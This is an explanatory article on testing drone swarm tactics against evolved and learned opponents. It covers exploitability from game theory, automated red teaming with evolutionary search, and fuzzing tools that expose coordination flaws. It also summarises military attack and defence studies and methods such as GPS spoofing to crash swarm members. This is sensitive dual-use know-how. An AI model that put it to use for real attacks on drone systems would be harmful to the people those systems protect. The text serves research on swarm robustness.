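# Testing drone swarm tactics with evolved and learned opponents

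## What it means to test a swarm by searching for an opponent

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually aircraft, that coordinate to carry out a task. The drones typically all follow the same rules. Each acts on data from its own sensors and messages from its neighbours, and in many designs no central computer directs them. Gaertner (2013), in *UAV Swarm Tactics*, adopts Clough's earlier working definition of a swarm as autonomous individuals with local sensing and reactive behaviour, whose interactions produce a collective behaviour. Armies are already testing such systems. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reported on a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems.

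Live exercises are expensive, and each one tests the swarm only against an enemy the organisers thought of. Simulation costs little enough that engineers can hold the swarm's rules fixed while a program searches for an opponent that beats it. The program tries an opponent, records how the swarm fared, alters the opponent and tries again, perhaps many thousands of times. Such a search is fairly easy to run, but interpreting the result is harder and requires some terms from game theory.

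### Weaknesses that no single drone has

Inspecting one drone reveals little about a swarm. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten small drones outdoors, each steering by only two influential neighbours. One setting controlled how strongly a drone turned to match its neighbours' heading, and another controlled how strongly it turned towards them. As the researchers raised the first setting, the group changed abruptly from a loose, disordered cluster to an aligned school. In simulation, a swarm of twenty needed a substantially higher alignment setting than a swarm of ten to become equally ordered. Drones with the same settings can therefore form an orderly group at one size and a disorderly group at another.

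An attacker can exploit this dependence between neighbours. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated five drones flying past an obstacle. False GPS signals push drone 4 a few metres to the right. Drone 5, which was about to pass the obstacle safely, is now too far from drone 4, so its formation-keeping rule pulls it towards drone 4. That pull outweighs the rule for avoiding obstacles, and drone 5 crashes even though it is following its rules, while drone 4 flies on undamaged. Checks designed for a single drone often ignore GPS deviations of up to ten metres, because ordinary GPS error is about as large.

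The outcome of even a straightforward fight can be hard to foresee. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) set 40 attackers against 40 defenders with the same weapons and flight dynamics. The attackers steered around the defenders, but the defenders did not try to avoid the attackers. Because of that one difference, the attackers spread out and slipped past the defenders, who ended up chasing them from behind. The attackers destroyed every defender and the site the defenders were guarding.

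A tester could write a list of scripted enemies and run the swarm against each. The list will contain the attacks that the tester can imagine, and few people would have put flying around the swarm near the top. Scripts are also predictable. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a work on video games, points out that players who have met a type of scripted opponent can anticipate and exploit its behavior. Similarly, when engineers tune a swarm against a script, a high score may reflect the script's predictable patterns more than the swarm's quality.

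### Nine numbers and what follows from them

Blue is the friendly swarm under test, and Red is the opponent that the search builds. A tactic is a rule that tells each agent what to do given what it observes. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) uses the word in this sense, as a colloquial name for what control engineers call a policy and game theorists call a strategy. A simulation run simulates one engagement from start to finish, usually with some randomness in where the drones begin and which shots hit. The payoff u(b, r) is Blue's average score over many runs with Blue using tactic b and Red using tactic r.

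Because the payoff is computed by averaging noisy runs, the result is only an estimate. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games built from simulation data, writes such payoffs with a hat to show this. If each run's score lies between 0 and 1, the average of a hundred independent runs has a standard error of at most 0.05.

Suppose Blue defends a site, and the payoff is the share of Red drones that Blue intercepts. Blue can concentrate its drones, spread them out, or hold some in reserve. Red can mass its drones on one approach, split them across several, or send decoys ahead of the main attack. The interception rates below are invented.

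| Blue's tactic | Red masses | Red splits | Red uses decoys | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hold a reserve | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Equal mix of the three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Red's best response to a Blue tactic is the Red tactic that gives Blue the lowest payoff. Red does best to split against a concentrated Blue, use decoys against a spread Blue, and mass against a reserve. The worst-case payoff of a Blue tactic b is its payoff against Red's best response, min over r of u(b, r), which is 0.2 for each of Blue's three plain tactics. Blue has best responses too, and in this table the two sides' choices repeat in a cycle if each side keeps switching to its best response to the other's latest choice.

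Blue can do better by being unpredictable. A mixed tactic draws one of the pure tactics at random before each engagement, with fixed odds. Red may know the odds but not the draw. If Blue gives each tactic a chance of one third, its expected payoff against a massed attack is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5, and the other two columns also give 0.5. The equal mix therefore guarantees Blue 0.5 on average, though it may get 0.2 in any single engagement.

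No mix guarantees Blue more than 0.5, because Red can also choose among its tactics with equal odds, and every row of the table then averages 0.5. The number at which the two guarantees meet is the value of the game, v. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits John von Neumann with first proving, in 1928, that such a meeting point exists in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the best mix exactly for a table of modest size.

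Exploitability is the gap between the value and a tactic's worst case:

exploitability of b = v − min over r of u(b, r)

Each pure tactic in the table has an exploitability of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A coin toss between concentrating and spreading scores 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35 against Red's three tactics, so its worst case is 0.35 and its exploitability is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define the gap the same way for each player and average the two, but only Blue's gap matters when testing Blue.

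The table also shows how an ordinary test can go wrong. Every Blue row averages 0.5 over Red's three tactics, so the average does not distinguish a tactic that Red can exploit from one that it cannot. A test can also leave out an enemy tactic. If the tester's list lacks the split attack, concentrating scores 0.8 and 0.5, the best record of the three pure tactics, and the tester reports a worst case of 0.5 when the true worst case is 0.2.

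Exploitability depends on which tactics the table includes. Suppose Red gains a fourth tactic, which is to watch how Blue deploys and then pick the attack that suits. Red can now hold Blue to 0.2 in every row, and choosing at random no longer helps Blue, because Red sees the choice before attacking. The value of the game falls to 0.2. The exploitability of concentrating falls from 0.3 to zero, although Blue intercepts no more drones than before. Anyone concerned with how many attackers get through should therefore look at the worst case as well as exploitability.

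### Too many tactics to tabulate

Real swarms have far more than three possible tactics a side. Even a very crude drone that distinguishes 20 situations and has 4 possible actions in each has 4 to the power of 20 possible rules, about a trillion. A full table would need a row for each rule and as many columns for Red. Actual drones have even more possible rules, because they observe continuous positions and speeds and choose continuous turns.

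Restricting the tactics to a few adjustable settings can still leave too many combinations to test. Gaertner simulated 50 Blue drones against 50 identical Red ones, keeping the rules fixed and varying twelve factors, including the starting positions, the preference for attack over defence, and the number of drones that a side may assign to one enemy. Running every combination was infeasible, so Gaertner used statistical designs that cover the range of settings with far fewer combinations.

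A search also samples the space, but it uses the results so far to decide where to look next. It might evaluate a few thousand Red tactics out of an astronomical number and return the one that hurt Blue most. Leaving noise aside, Blue's performance against that tactic is an upper bound on its worst-case performance. Blue could do worse against a tactic the search never tried, and the search doesn't put a limit on how much worse.

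### Finding a weakness, training a better Blue, measuring robustness

People run such searches for three purposes, and a method that serves one of them may fail another.

Finding a weakness is the least demanding goal. One Red that reliably beats Blue in the simulator is enough, however the program found it, and engineers can replay the engagement to see what went wrong. But a tool that is good at finding weaknesses can still be a poor measure of how safe a swarm is. Yao and colleagues built a tool that searched for spoofing attacks of the kind that crashed drone 5. On one widely used swarm algorithm, its average success rate was 48.8%. On another it found no attacks, and a tester with no other tool might have called that algorithm safe. The group then wrote a second tool with a different search method, which found attacks on both algorithms, with average success rates of 60.2% on one and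 86.5% on the other.

When the aim is to train a better Blue, the opponents must instead push Blue towards tactics that also work outside training. Allen compared two ways of guiding interceptors against an intruding swarm. The baseline method optimises the defence against a prescribed intruder behaviour. The game-theoretic method assumes the intruders will reply as well as they can, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of tactics where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Against intruders capable of evasive manoeuvres, the game-theoretic method raised the rate of successful defence from 94.6% to 96.8%. The simulated intruders could not see the defenders or react to them. The comparison is good evidence that planning against a clever enemy improved the defence, but the 96.8% figure is not much use as a measure of how the defence would fare against one.

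To measure a swarm's robustness, a tester needs the worst case, or at least a reliable estimate of it. The score that guided the search is a poor estimate, partly because of luck. The lowest of a thousand noisy payoffs is probably lower than the true payoff of the tactic that produced it, so the tester should run that Red tactic again with fresh random numbers before reporting a figure.

Flaws in the simulator are more serious. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, optimised the flight paths of defenders whose presence repels attackers. One of their models tracked each defender's probability of survival but kept its repelling effect at full strength however low that probability fell. The optimiser therefore chose paths along which defenders that were almost certainly dead kept driving attackers away, which the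 researchers named "ghost herding". When they flew the same paths in separate simulations that removed each drone once it was destroyed, Blue's defence was much weaker than the optimiser had scored it. A search for Red tactics can exploit a simulator in the same way and find a weakness that no real enemy could use.

Even a correct worst case does not show how good a tactic is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a player can be, because each loses every game to its best response. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can beat the program, which would immediately distinguish the two.

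### One side adapting, or both

In a one-sided search, Blue's rules are fixed and only Red adapts. Blue is then part of Red's environment, so any method for optimising a single player will work. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of Red tactics, scores each against Blue, and breeds altered copies of the better ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts a single Red policy, often a neural network, so that actions followed by good results become more likely. With either method, scores from different stages of the search are comparable because Red always faces the same Blue.

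In co-evolution, both sides adapt, and each is scored against the other. Blue repairs the weakness that Red has found, Red looks for another, and so on. *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), for instance, trains a Blue swarm and Red interceptors against each other's accumulated tactics. The opponents can grow harder as Blue improves, without anyone having to design them. However, the best tactic for one side keeps changing with the other's, a problem that *COvolve* (2026), a work on co-evolving policies and the environments that challenge them, calls a moving target. If Red wins 70% of its engagements today and 50% next week, it may have got worse or may be facing a better Blue, and the win rate alone doesn't show which.

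## Evolving an attacker against fixed tactics

Armed forces have long tested their plans by red teaming, in which a group of people plays the enemy and looks for ways to win. In the early 2000s, analysts began to automate part of this work. They took an agent-based simulation, in which every soldier, boat or vehicle follows its own simple rules, and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the enemy's rules. This technique is called automated red teaming. In its basic form, only the enemy evolves, while the tactics of the friendly side, Blue, stay fixed. The early studies modeled boats, guards and tanks, but the procedure is the same for drones.

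### One search, step by step

In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011) simulated three Blue boats patrolling a coast on fixed routes while two to five unarmed Red boats tried to reach land. Each Blue boat patrolled at speed 60 and, when it sighted a Red boat, gave chase at speed 80. The simulation ran in MANA, a combat model from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency in which agents move across a grid.

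The first step is to write Red's tactic as a list of numbers. One number sets the boats' speed, from 0 to 100. The others run from −100 to 100, and each sets how strongly a boat moves towards something (positive) or away from it (negative), such as a Blue patrol boat or another Red boat. For example, a Red boat with −90 for enemies stays far away from the Blue patrols.

The algorithm begins with 20 random lists and simulates each one 20 times. It then gives each list a score, usually called its fitness:

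score = n² × (share of runs in which a Red boat lands) − (average number of Red boats lost) + n

Here n is the number of Red boats. A group of five that landed in 98% of runs and lost 1.24 boats on average scored 25 × 0.98 − 1.24 + 5 = 28.26.

Next the algorithm picks pairs of lists as parents, favouring those with high scores. It blends each pair's numbers, makes small random changes, and fills a new generation with the results. It also carries over the best list from the old generation unchanged. Then it simulates and scores the new generation. After 50 generations it returns the best list.

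Ranjeet and colleagues ran the winning lists 50 more times each. Two Red boats got through in 95% of runs, and five in 98%. The pair went around the patrols. In a group of three, one boat drew the patrols away while the others slipped past, and the larger groups also used some boats as distractions.

The scoring formula may explain part of that difference. With five boats, losing one lowers the score by a point and each extra percentage point of success adds a quarter of a point, so sacrificing a boat improves the score only if it raises the success rate by more than four percentage points. With two boats, the success rate must rise by more than 25 percentage points. The formula therefore favours caution in small groups and sacrifice in large ones, regardless of which tactics work at sea.

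Red's speed also needs checking. Every winning list set it to 100, the maximum, while the Blue boats chased at 80. The search put no penalty on speed, so nothing favored a lower value. Before redesigning the patrol, an analyst would want to know whether real intruders would have the faster boats.

### Why each candidate runs many times

Each average score comes from repeated runs, which analysts call replicates. They need many replicates because chance strongly affects the scores in this kind of search, as Yang, Abbass and Sarker point out in *Characterizing warfare in red teaming* (2006).

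Comparing Reds reliably takes many replicates, because halving the typical error requires four times as many runs. Suppose one Red would succeed in 60% of engagements in the long run and another in 50%. If each runs 20 times, the weaker Red will record more successes than the stronger about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten. With 80 runs each, the weaker Red will come out ahead less than one time in ten.

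A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between testing many Reds with a few runs each and testing fewer Reds with more runs each. Underrating a good Red does little harm, because it may reappear in a later generation. A Red that scores well by luck can do more damage if the algorithm stores its score and never reruns it, since it may then stay in first place for the rest of the search.

The coastal search needed 20 lists × 50 generations × 20 replicates, or 20,000 simulations. Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) ran a much larger search in *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, scoring 20,000 candidates with 30 replicates each, or 600,000 simulations. Evolutionary algorithms also make random choices, so two searches with the same settings can produce different results. The team therefore ran the entire search six times, for a total of 3.6 million simulations.

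### Early results on land

In one of the first tests, *Breaking Blue* (2004), Upton, Johnson and McDonald set Red agents against the Blue defenders of a fixed structure. Blue's settings, which might represent the number of guards or the layout of sensors, stayed the same. The algorithm evolved Red's behaviour and equipment over 25 generations of 80 candidates, with 50 replicates, for 100,000 simulations in all. The group's main lesson was that adjusting parameters alone gave too little variety in the attacks, and they proposed letting the algorithm change the structure of the agents as well.

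Singapore's DSO National Laboratories developed the technique further and applied it to urban combat. *High-dimensional Objective-based Data Farming* (Zeng, Decraene and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the search could alter only eight behavioural parameters for Red, including the squad's aggressiveness and cohesion. Changing them raised Red's survivability by 27% without new weapons or extra troops.

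In a related study, Lee and Ang (2006), in *Team 7*, compared three compositions of a Blue armoured company that had to clear a route through a built-up area. Red had 44 vehicles and rocket gunners, some waiting in ambush and some arriving later as reinforcements. An evolutionary search varied 21 numbers describing the behaviour of Red's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles.

| Blue company | Blue losses, original Red | Blue losses, evolved Red | Red losses, original Red | Red losses, evolved Red |
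|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tanks (19 vehicles) | 5.4 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 23.4 |
| Balanced (17 vehicles) | 8.8 | 11.1 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
| Mostly indirect fire (14 vehicles) | 8.8 | 12.1 | 28.6 | 22.0 |

Against the original Red, the balanced company and the indirect-fire company each lost 8.8 vehicles on average. Against the evolved Red, the balanced company lost 11.1 of its 17 vehicles and the indirect-fire company lost 12.1 of its 14. The tank company did best in both tests, so in this case the search strengthened the case for a choice that results from the ordinary simulation already supported.

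In all three cases, the search raised the stealth of Red's ambushing vehicles above 92, where the maximum was 99. Stealth carried no penalty, like speed in the coastal study, so this result adds little to the obvious point that hidden enemies are dangerous. The search also spread out Red's reinforcing tanks in all three cases, which Lee and Ang link, for two of the companies, to avoiding Blue's supporting fire. This is a more useful warning because real tank crews could already do it.

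### What the search may change

Whoever sets up a search decides which parts of Red to hard-code and which to leave to the evolutionary algorithm. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes this choice for simulated cyber attack and defence. Hard-coding more of Red's logic makes the search space smaller and simpler, but it also rules out some attacks in advance. The Red boats in the coastal study could not jam Blue's radios or pose as Blue boats, because none of their numbers controlled either action. Hingston, Preuss and Spierling (2010), in *RedTNet*, note the same limit in searches for game strategies.

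Decraene and colleagues followed up the proposal from *Breaking Blue* and let the algorithm change Red's routes. In their scenario, seven Blue vessels patrol an anchorage with ten commercial ships, and five Red vessels attack it. The algorithm evolved each Red vessel's starting point, end point and one to five waypoints, together with three behavioural settings. They call this an evolvable simulation because part of the model's structure changes along with its settings.

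The search aimed to destroy as many commercial ships as possible while losing as few Red vessels as possible. The algorithm kept every plan that no other plan matched or beat on both goals, rather than combining the goals in one formula. An analyst could then choose between an attack that destroyed more ships but lost more Red vessels and one that did less damage with fewer losses.

An earlier study of the same anchorage had found that routes with three waypoints worked best. Decraene and colleagues noticed that the simulation may have been stopping before Red's vessels could reach a fourth, which would likely explain the result. They raised the time limit from 250 steps to 2,000 and expected more elaborate routes, but 137 of the 139 best plans used a single waypoint. They suggested that the anchorage was small enough for five vessels to cover without detours.

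To test that explanation, they enlarged the anchorage, doubled the number of commercial ships to 20 and left Red with one vessel. This time 43 of the 46 best plans used two or more waypoints. On one route with five waypoints, the attacker passed through gaps between the patrols, destroyed 9.3 ships on average and survived in 80% of runs. The route exposes a weakness in the simulated patrol plan, in which Blue vessels kept to set paths. Whether it would work against real patrols depends partly on how regular they are, since a route that relies on their timing might fail if Blue varied its schedule.

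Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of scenario but evolved 60 parameters in one experiment and 80 in another. Even a simple MANA model can have more than 1,000 parameters, and experts usually relied on experience and intuition to choose fewer than ten to evolve. Such a search may do little more than confirm what the experts already suspected. With more parameters, Zeng and colleagues found an odd attack in which the Red vessels were repelled by their own waypoints and strongly attracted to the centre of the map. The Red vessels destroyed half of the commercial ships without losing any of their own.

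Earlier searches had never produced this attack. Decraene and colleagues could not have found it, because they required every Red vessel to have at least some tendency to follow its route. This was a sensible way to keep Red from doing nothing, but it also excluded a whole family of attacks.

Evolving every parameter also leaves most of the possible Reds untested. With 60 parameters there were about 10 to the power of 133 possible Reds, and the search could try only 10,000. Zeng and colleagues picked 30 of the 60 parameters by looking at how widely their values were spread partway through a search, then started again with only those. The smaller search did slightly better than the one with all 60, although choosing the 30 had first required a search over all 60. Searches with 15 parameters did clearly worse than either.

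### Neural networks in place of settings

A neural network can represent far more complicated reactions than a list of attractions and repulsions can, and by 2018 computers were fast enough to evolve one for a swarm. In *Model-Based Stochastic Search for Large Scale Optimization of Multi-Agent UAV Swarms*, Fan, Theodorou and Reeder (2018) trained 50 fixed-wing aircraft to attack a base defended by 20 quadcopters. Only the attackers adapted, so the quadcopters were in Blue's position, although the paper reverses the colours. The quadcopters followed a hand-written rule that spread them evenly over the base. When enemies appeared, they went for the closest one, matched its altitude and fired.

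Each attacking aircraft fed its network 102 numbers describing its own state, its five nearest teammates, the five nearest enemies and the two bases, and the network returned a direction to fly in. All 50 aircraft shared the same network, which had more than 70,000 adjustable weights, compared with 21 numbers in the urban study.

Breeding lists of 70,000 numbers in pairs would be a slow way to improve them. Fan and colleagues used a method called evolution strategies, which keeps one list of weights, θ, and moves it a little at each step. The algorithm makes N copies of θ, adds a different set of small random changes ε to each, and simulates them all. It then updates the weights:

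new θ = θ + (α / Nσ) × (s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + s_Nε_N)

The number s for each copy depends on its score's rank among the copies, σ is the typical size of the random changes, and α sets the size of the step. The weights therefore move in the direction of the changes that scored high. Fan and colleagues used 300 copies per step. The simulations are independent, so they can run in parallel, and training took two days on a 244-thread machine.

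The score gave 10 points for each enemy destroyed and 50 for each aircraft that crashed into the base. During training, the attackers learned to form a V quickly and approach together, then split up, with some diving at the base and others fighting the quadcopters. Since each quadcopter went for the nearest enemy, the aircraft that stayed to fight may have been drawing defenders away from the base. An analyst can't check this by reading the neural network's 70,000 weights, and would have to watch replays and run further tests. For the coastal boats, an analyst can work out Red's approach directly from the evolved numbers.

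### A search from the defender's side

The same loop can evolve the defence against a fixed attacker. In *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026) evolved teams of Blue drones that protect a target from a Red swarm. The Red drones start from random positions and fly towards the target along wavy paths of random width and frequency, without reacting to the defenders.

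Douglas and colleagues used short programs instead of neural networks to control the Blue drones. Each drone follows one program from a set, such as intercepting an attacker at its predicted position or circling the target. People wrote some of these programs and large language models wrote others. The evolutionary algorithm chooses a program, a starting place and one parameter for every drone in the team. The simulator is written in JAX, a Google library for fast parallel computation, and runs on a supercomputer. The algorithm starts from 1,024 candidate teams and scores each over 128 simulated attacks. One generation of that size takes about 131,000 simulations, more than the entire 2004 test.

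Even so, evolving a large team directly failed. With 30 defenders against 20 attackers, the best team won 13% of the time. Douglas and colleagues therefore first evolved small teams of up to eight defenders against up to five attackers, and recorded how often each size of team won. They then divided a large attack into groups, assigned a small team to each group, and estimated the chance of stopping every attacker by multiplying the teams' win rates.

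When eight attackers face ten defenders, the attackers can split into groups of five and three, met by seven and three defenders. Multiplying the best small teams' win rates then gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. Groups of four, three and one, met by five, four and one defenders, give 0.97 × 1.00 × 0.99 = 0.96, so the second division looks better. Dynamic programming finds the best division without working through every possibility from scratch. The researchers assembled full teams this way, tested them in the complete simulation, and used the results to correct their ratings of the small teams.

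The best assembled team won 69% of the time with 30 defenders against 20 attackers. The simulator and the attackers had not changed, so the earlier 13% was due to the search method and was a poor measure of how good a defence could be. Correcting the ratings helped most when Blue had fewer extra drones. With 26 defenders against the same 20 attackers, the average win rate of the top tenth of teams rose from 23% to 45%.

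Small-team win rates poorly predicted the results of large battles. Thirty attackers could be treated as ten groups of three, with four or five of the 45 defenders assigned to each. The best small teams win such fights more than 99% of the time, so multiplying their win rates gives a chance above 95% of stopping all thirty. The best full team in the experiments did so 53% of the time. Multiplying the rates assumes that the groups fight separately, but in the full simulation they share airspace and affect one another.

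These win rates also depend on the scripted Red. The successful large teams relied mainly on predicting where attackers would be and on ranking them by threat. Prediction should work well against a drone on a smooth wavy path, but less well against one that turned away whenever a defender approached. Douglas and colleagues list changing enemy behaviour among the things they have yet to add.

### What a frozen Blue leaves out

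Because Blue stays the same, scores are comparable throughout the search, and a rising score curve shows that the attacks are improving, provided there are enough replicates to rule out luck. When the curve flattens, this search has stopped finding better attacks.

A one-sided search doesn't show how Blue could respond. Decraene and colleagues observe that people still have to work out by hand how to repair the weakness it finds. A Red that wins 95% of the time may have found a basic flaw in Blue's tactics or a mistake that Blue could correct by changing a few numbers, and the win rate is the same in both cases.

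Ranjeet and colleagues tried the repair in the coastal study by freezing the evolved pair of Red boats and letting the algorithm adjust Blue instead. Red's success rate fell from 95% to 32%. The new Blue boats chased more aggressively and kept further apart once they had sighted an enemy. They also chased at speed 100 instead of 80, so some of the improvement came from faster boats.

The 32% applies only to the Red that the new patrol was evolved to stop. Ranjeet and colleagues warn against assuming the patrol is now effective, because different Red tactics might defeat it. To find out, they would have to freeze the new Blue, search for another Red, and perhaps repair Blue again. Automated Co-Evolution lets the computer adapt both sides. In *Team 1*, Lauren, Silwood and colleagues applied it to protecting a ship from pirates and fast attack craft.

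## Hostile agents that break a swarm's coordination

In the searches described so far, Red won by destroying Blue's forces or slipping past them. In another group of one-sided searches, Red controls only one or a few agents, which in some studies are not allowed to touch a Blue drone. Red can then win only if Blue's own rules make the Blue drones collide, get stuck or stop working together.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices among the agents, not by any single agent's inability to act well alone. For example, two drones might dodge an obstacle by turning into the same gap. A drone falling because its motor burned out would not count. A collective weakness is anything in the swarm's rules that makes coordination failures possible. The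 main kinds differ in what the drones rely on.

| What the drones rely on | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Adding several steering rules together | The rules conflict, and their sum points at an obstacle |
| Their neighbours' positions | One misplaced drone pulls others off course |
| One number that describes the whole group | The number looks normal while one drone is stuck |
| Members finishing the tasks they take on | The group waits for a drone that cannot finish |
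| Acting together on the same target | Members arrive separately or split their effort |
| Keeping away from outsiders | Outsiders can push the group where they like |

These failures can happen with no enemy present. Gross and colleagues look for them in learned teams by comparing the agents' forecasts of their total reward. All the agents receive the same reward, so their forecasts should roughly agree. If one agent forecasts 100 and another 20 from the same starting position, the tool picks that position for a full test. In most of the set-ups they tried, this exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm alone. A tester can also use a hostile agent to create awkward situations deliberately.

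### Attack drones that may not ram

*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) adapts fuzz testing, which feeds software many altered inputs and watches for failures. Here the input is a Red drone flying near the Blue swarm. Red knows Blue's mission and algorithm but cannot tamper with Blue's hardware or software. Red also may not ram Blue's drones, a rule the paper justifies by cost, since a crashed attacker cannot attack again. The ban also makes the test more informative, because ramming would damage almost any swarm, however good its rules.

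Each test specifies where the Red drone starts and which of four strategies it follows: pushing a Blue drone backwards, chasing one, flying between two, or herding the group from its outer edge. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated defenders that herd an entire attacking swarm by surrounding it and guiding it to a safe area. When a second swarm appeared, the defenders drove the first one towards it, waited for the two to merge, and surrounded them both.

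A fuzzer needs a way to tell whether a test that caused no failure is worth following up. Ordinary fuzzers favour inputs that run new code, but this works badly for swarms because their software repeats the same loop so often that a few tests run nearly all of it. Comparing flight paths doesn't work either, because the same test gives different paths each time.

Jung and colleagues instead measure which objects each Blue drone is reacting to. They rerun the moment without the Red drone and record how far the Blue drone's position shifts. They do the same for each obstacle and each of the other Blue drones, removing one at a time. An object's degree of causal contribution is its share of the total shift:

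contribution of object i = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

If removing the Red drone moves the Blue leader by 0.6 metres, removing an obstacle moves it by 0.3 metres, and removing a neighbour moves it by 0.1 metres, their contributions are 60%, 30% and 10%. Shifts of six, three and one centimetres would give the same percentages, so the measure shows what a drone is responding to but not how strongly it responds.

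The tool computes these percentages throughout the mission and compares the curves with those from earlier tests. If the swarm reacted in a new way, the next test keeps the Red drone's strategy and changes its starting position slightly, in case similar tests reveal more. If the reaction resembles an old one, the next test changes both the position and the strategy substantially. Two curves count as the same if they are at least as similar as the lowest similarity seen when one unchanged test was run 100 times.

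The evolutionary searches for Red tactics breed new tactics from those that scored best. SwarmFlawFinder instead steers its search towards unfamiliar reactions from the swarm, whether or not they did any harm, though it saves every failure it finds.

### Forty-two flaws in four algorithms

Jung and colleagues looked for published swarm algorithms with source code and found 46, of which 26 ran. Most of those had no real cooperation between drones or no way to add an outside object, so only four remained. The team tested each for 24 hours. A mission failed if a Blue drone crashed into an obstacle or another Blue drone, or if the mission took about twice its normal time. Collisions with the Red drone did not count as failures.

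| Algorithm | Task | Blue drones | Flaws found | Flaws found without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Fly in formation to a destination | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| SocraticSwarm | Search an area | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Sciadro | Search a wide area in changing groups | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Pietro's algorithm | Search and rescue | 15 | 8 | 4 |

The 4,684 failed missions resulted from 42 distinct flaws with 15 root causes. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42 flaws and 34 of the fixes the team proposed. All four algorithms are research programs, so the count is weak evidence of how many flaws a commercial or military swarm would have.

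The last column of the table comes from a version of the tool that ignored causal contributions and searched only near tests that had already caused a failure. It produced 3,556 failed missions, about three quarters as many as the full tool, but many were repeats, and it found only 23 of the 42 flaws. When the researchers confined this version to the area that the full tool had explored, it found 33. According to their analysis, the nine it still missed depend on timing, such as a Red drone arriving just as the swarm makes a turn. They also note that this version's results depend heavily on chance, so the size of the gap may not be reliable.

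Jung and colleagues placed attack drones at 0.2-metre intervals throughout the space to collect a nearly complete set of Blue reactions. Even the guided search covered only 63.5% of that set on average in 24 hours, compared with 28.5% for the unguided version.

### Why the swarms got stuck

In Adaptive Swarm, a leader and three followers carry an object on strings. The algorithm computes the centroid, the average of all four positions, so that the leader can determine whether the group is keeping up. In one failed mission, a Red drone chased the second follower, which sped up and blocked the third follower's path. The third follower stopped behind a wall while the other drones flew on.

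A stranded drone has little effect on the swarm's average position, or centroid. If three drones advance by one metre and the fourth does not move, the centroid still advances by 0.75 metres. The leader therefore kept going when it should have waited, and eventually the whole group was stuck. The problem is worse in larger swarms: in a swarm of 20, one stranded drone slows the centroid by only 5%. Jung and colleagues fixed the flaw with two lines of code that check each drone's distance from the centroid and make the leader wait if one has fallen far behind.

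SocraticSwarm assigns search tasks by auction. Each drone bids for tasks, and the algorithm waits for the winner to finish. It originally did not remove crashed drones from the auction, so when it assigned a task to one, it waited indefinitely and the remaining drones never finished the search. Ten lines of code that take tasks back from crashed drones fixed this. A Red drone exposed the mistake, but a dead battery could do the same, so the fix is useful even without an enemy.

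Causal contributions can also help explain a failure afterwards. In another Adaptive Swarm mission, a Red drone pushed the leader backwards into a follower, which hit a wall. Just before the crash, the other Blue drones contributed nothing to the leader's movements, although they were very close to it. This was because the leader's source code had no rule for avoiding its followers. The developers had assumed that it would always fly ahead of them.

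### When one repair undoes another

Jung and colleagues tested each repair for another 24 hours, and in every case the flaw it targeted disappeared. Combining the repairs to Adaptive Swarm was harder. Its drones had also been noticing obstacles and intruders too late, and one repair made them react earlier and more strongly. With that repair alone, crashes fell from 708 to 126, but stalls caused by the centroid rose from 242 to 453. Some of the additional stalls may have occurred in missions that would previously have crashed first.

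With all the repairs in place, the crashes stopped, but 104 missions still stalled or ran late. The researchers traced this to a conflict between two repairs, one that made the leader wait for stragglers and one that made drones avoid obstacles more strongly. Near an obstacle, some drones held back and the rest waited for them. Halving the increase in obstacle avoidance solved the problem, and a further 24-hour search found no failures. The combined repairs to Adaptive Swarm added 11.4% overhead.

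Verdoucq and colleagues found that a hostile intruder disturbed their flock most when the flock's settings were close to the point where it switches between disordered and aligned flight. An engineer who adjusts such a swarm to fix one problem should therefore check whether the new settings have moved it closer to that point.

### Measuring how close a swarm is to failing

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *RSFuzz* that causal contributions take too long to compute. For a mission of 1,400 steps with 15 drones and four other objects, a single test needs 1,400 × 19 = 26,600 extra simulations. Their tool, RSFuzz, instead measures how close the swarm is to breaking five rules. Each drone must keep a safe distance from obstacles, stay below a speed limit, stay below an acceleration limit, and stay neither too near nor too far from its neighbours. The swarm must also keep approaching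 its goal.

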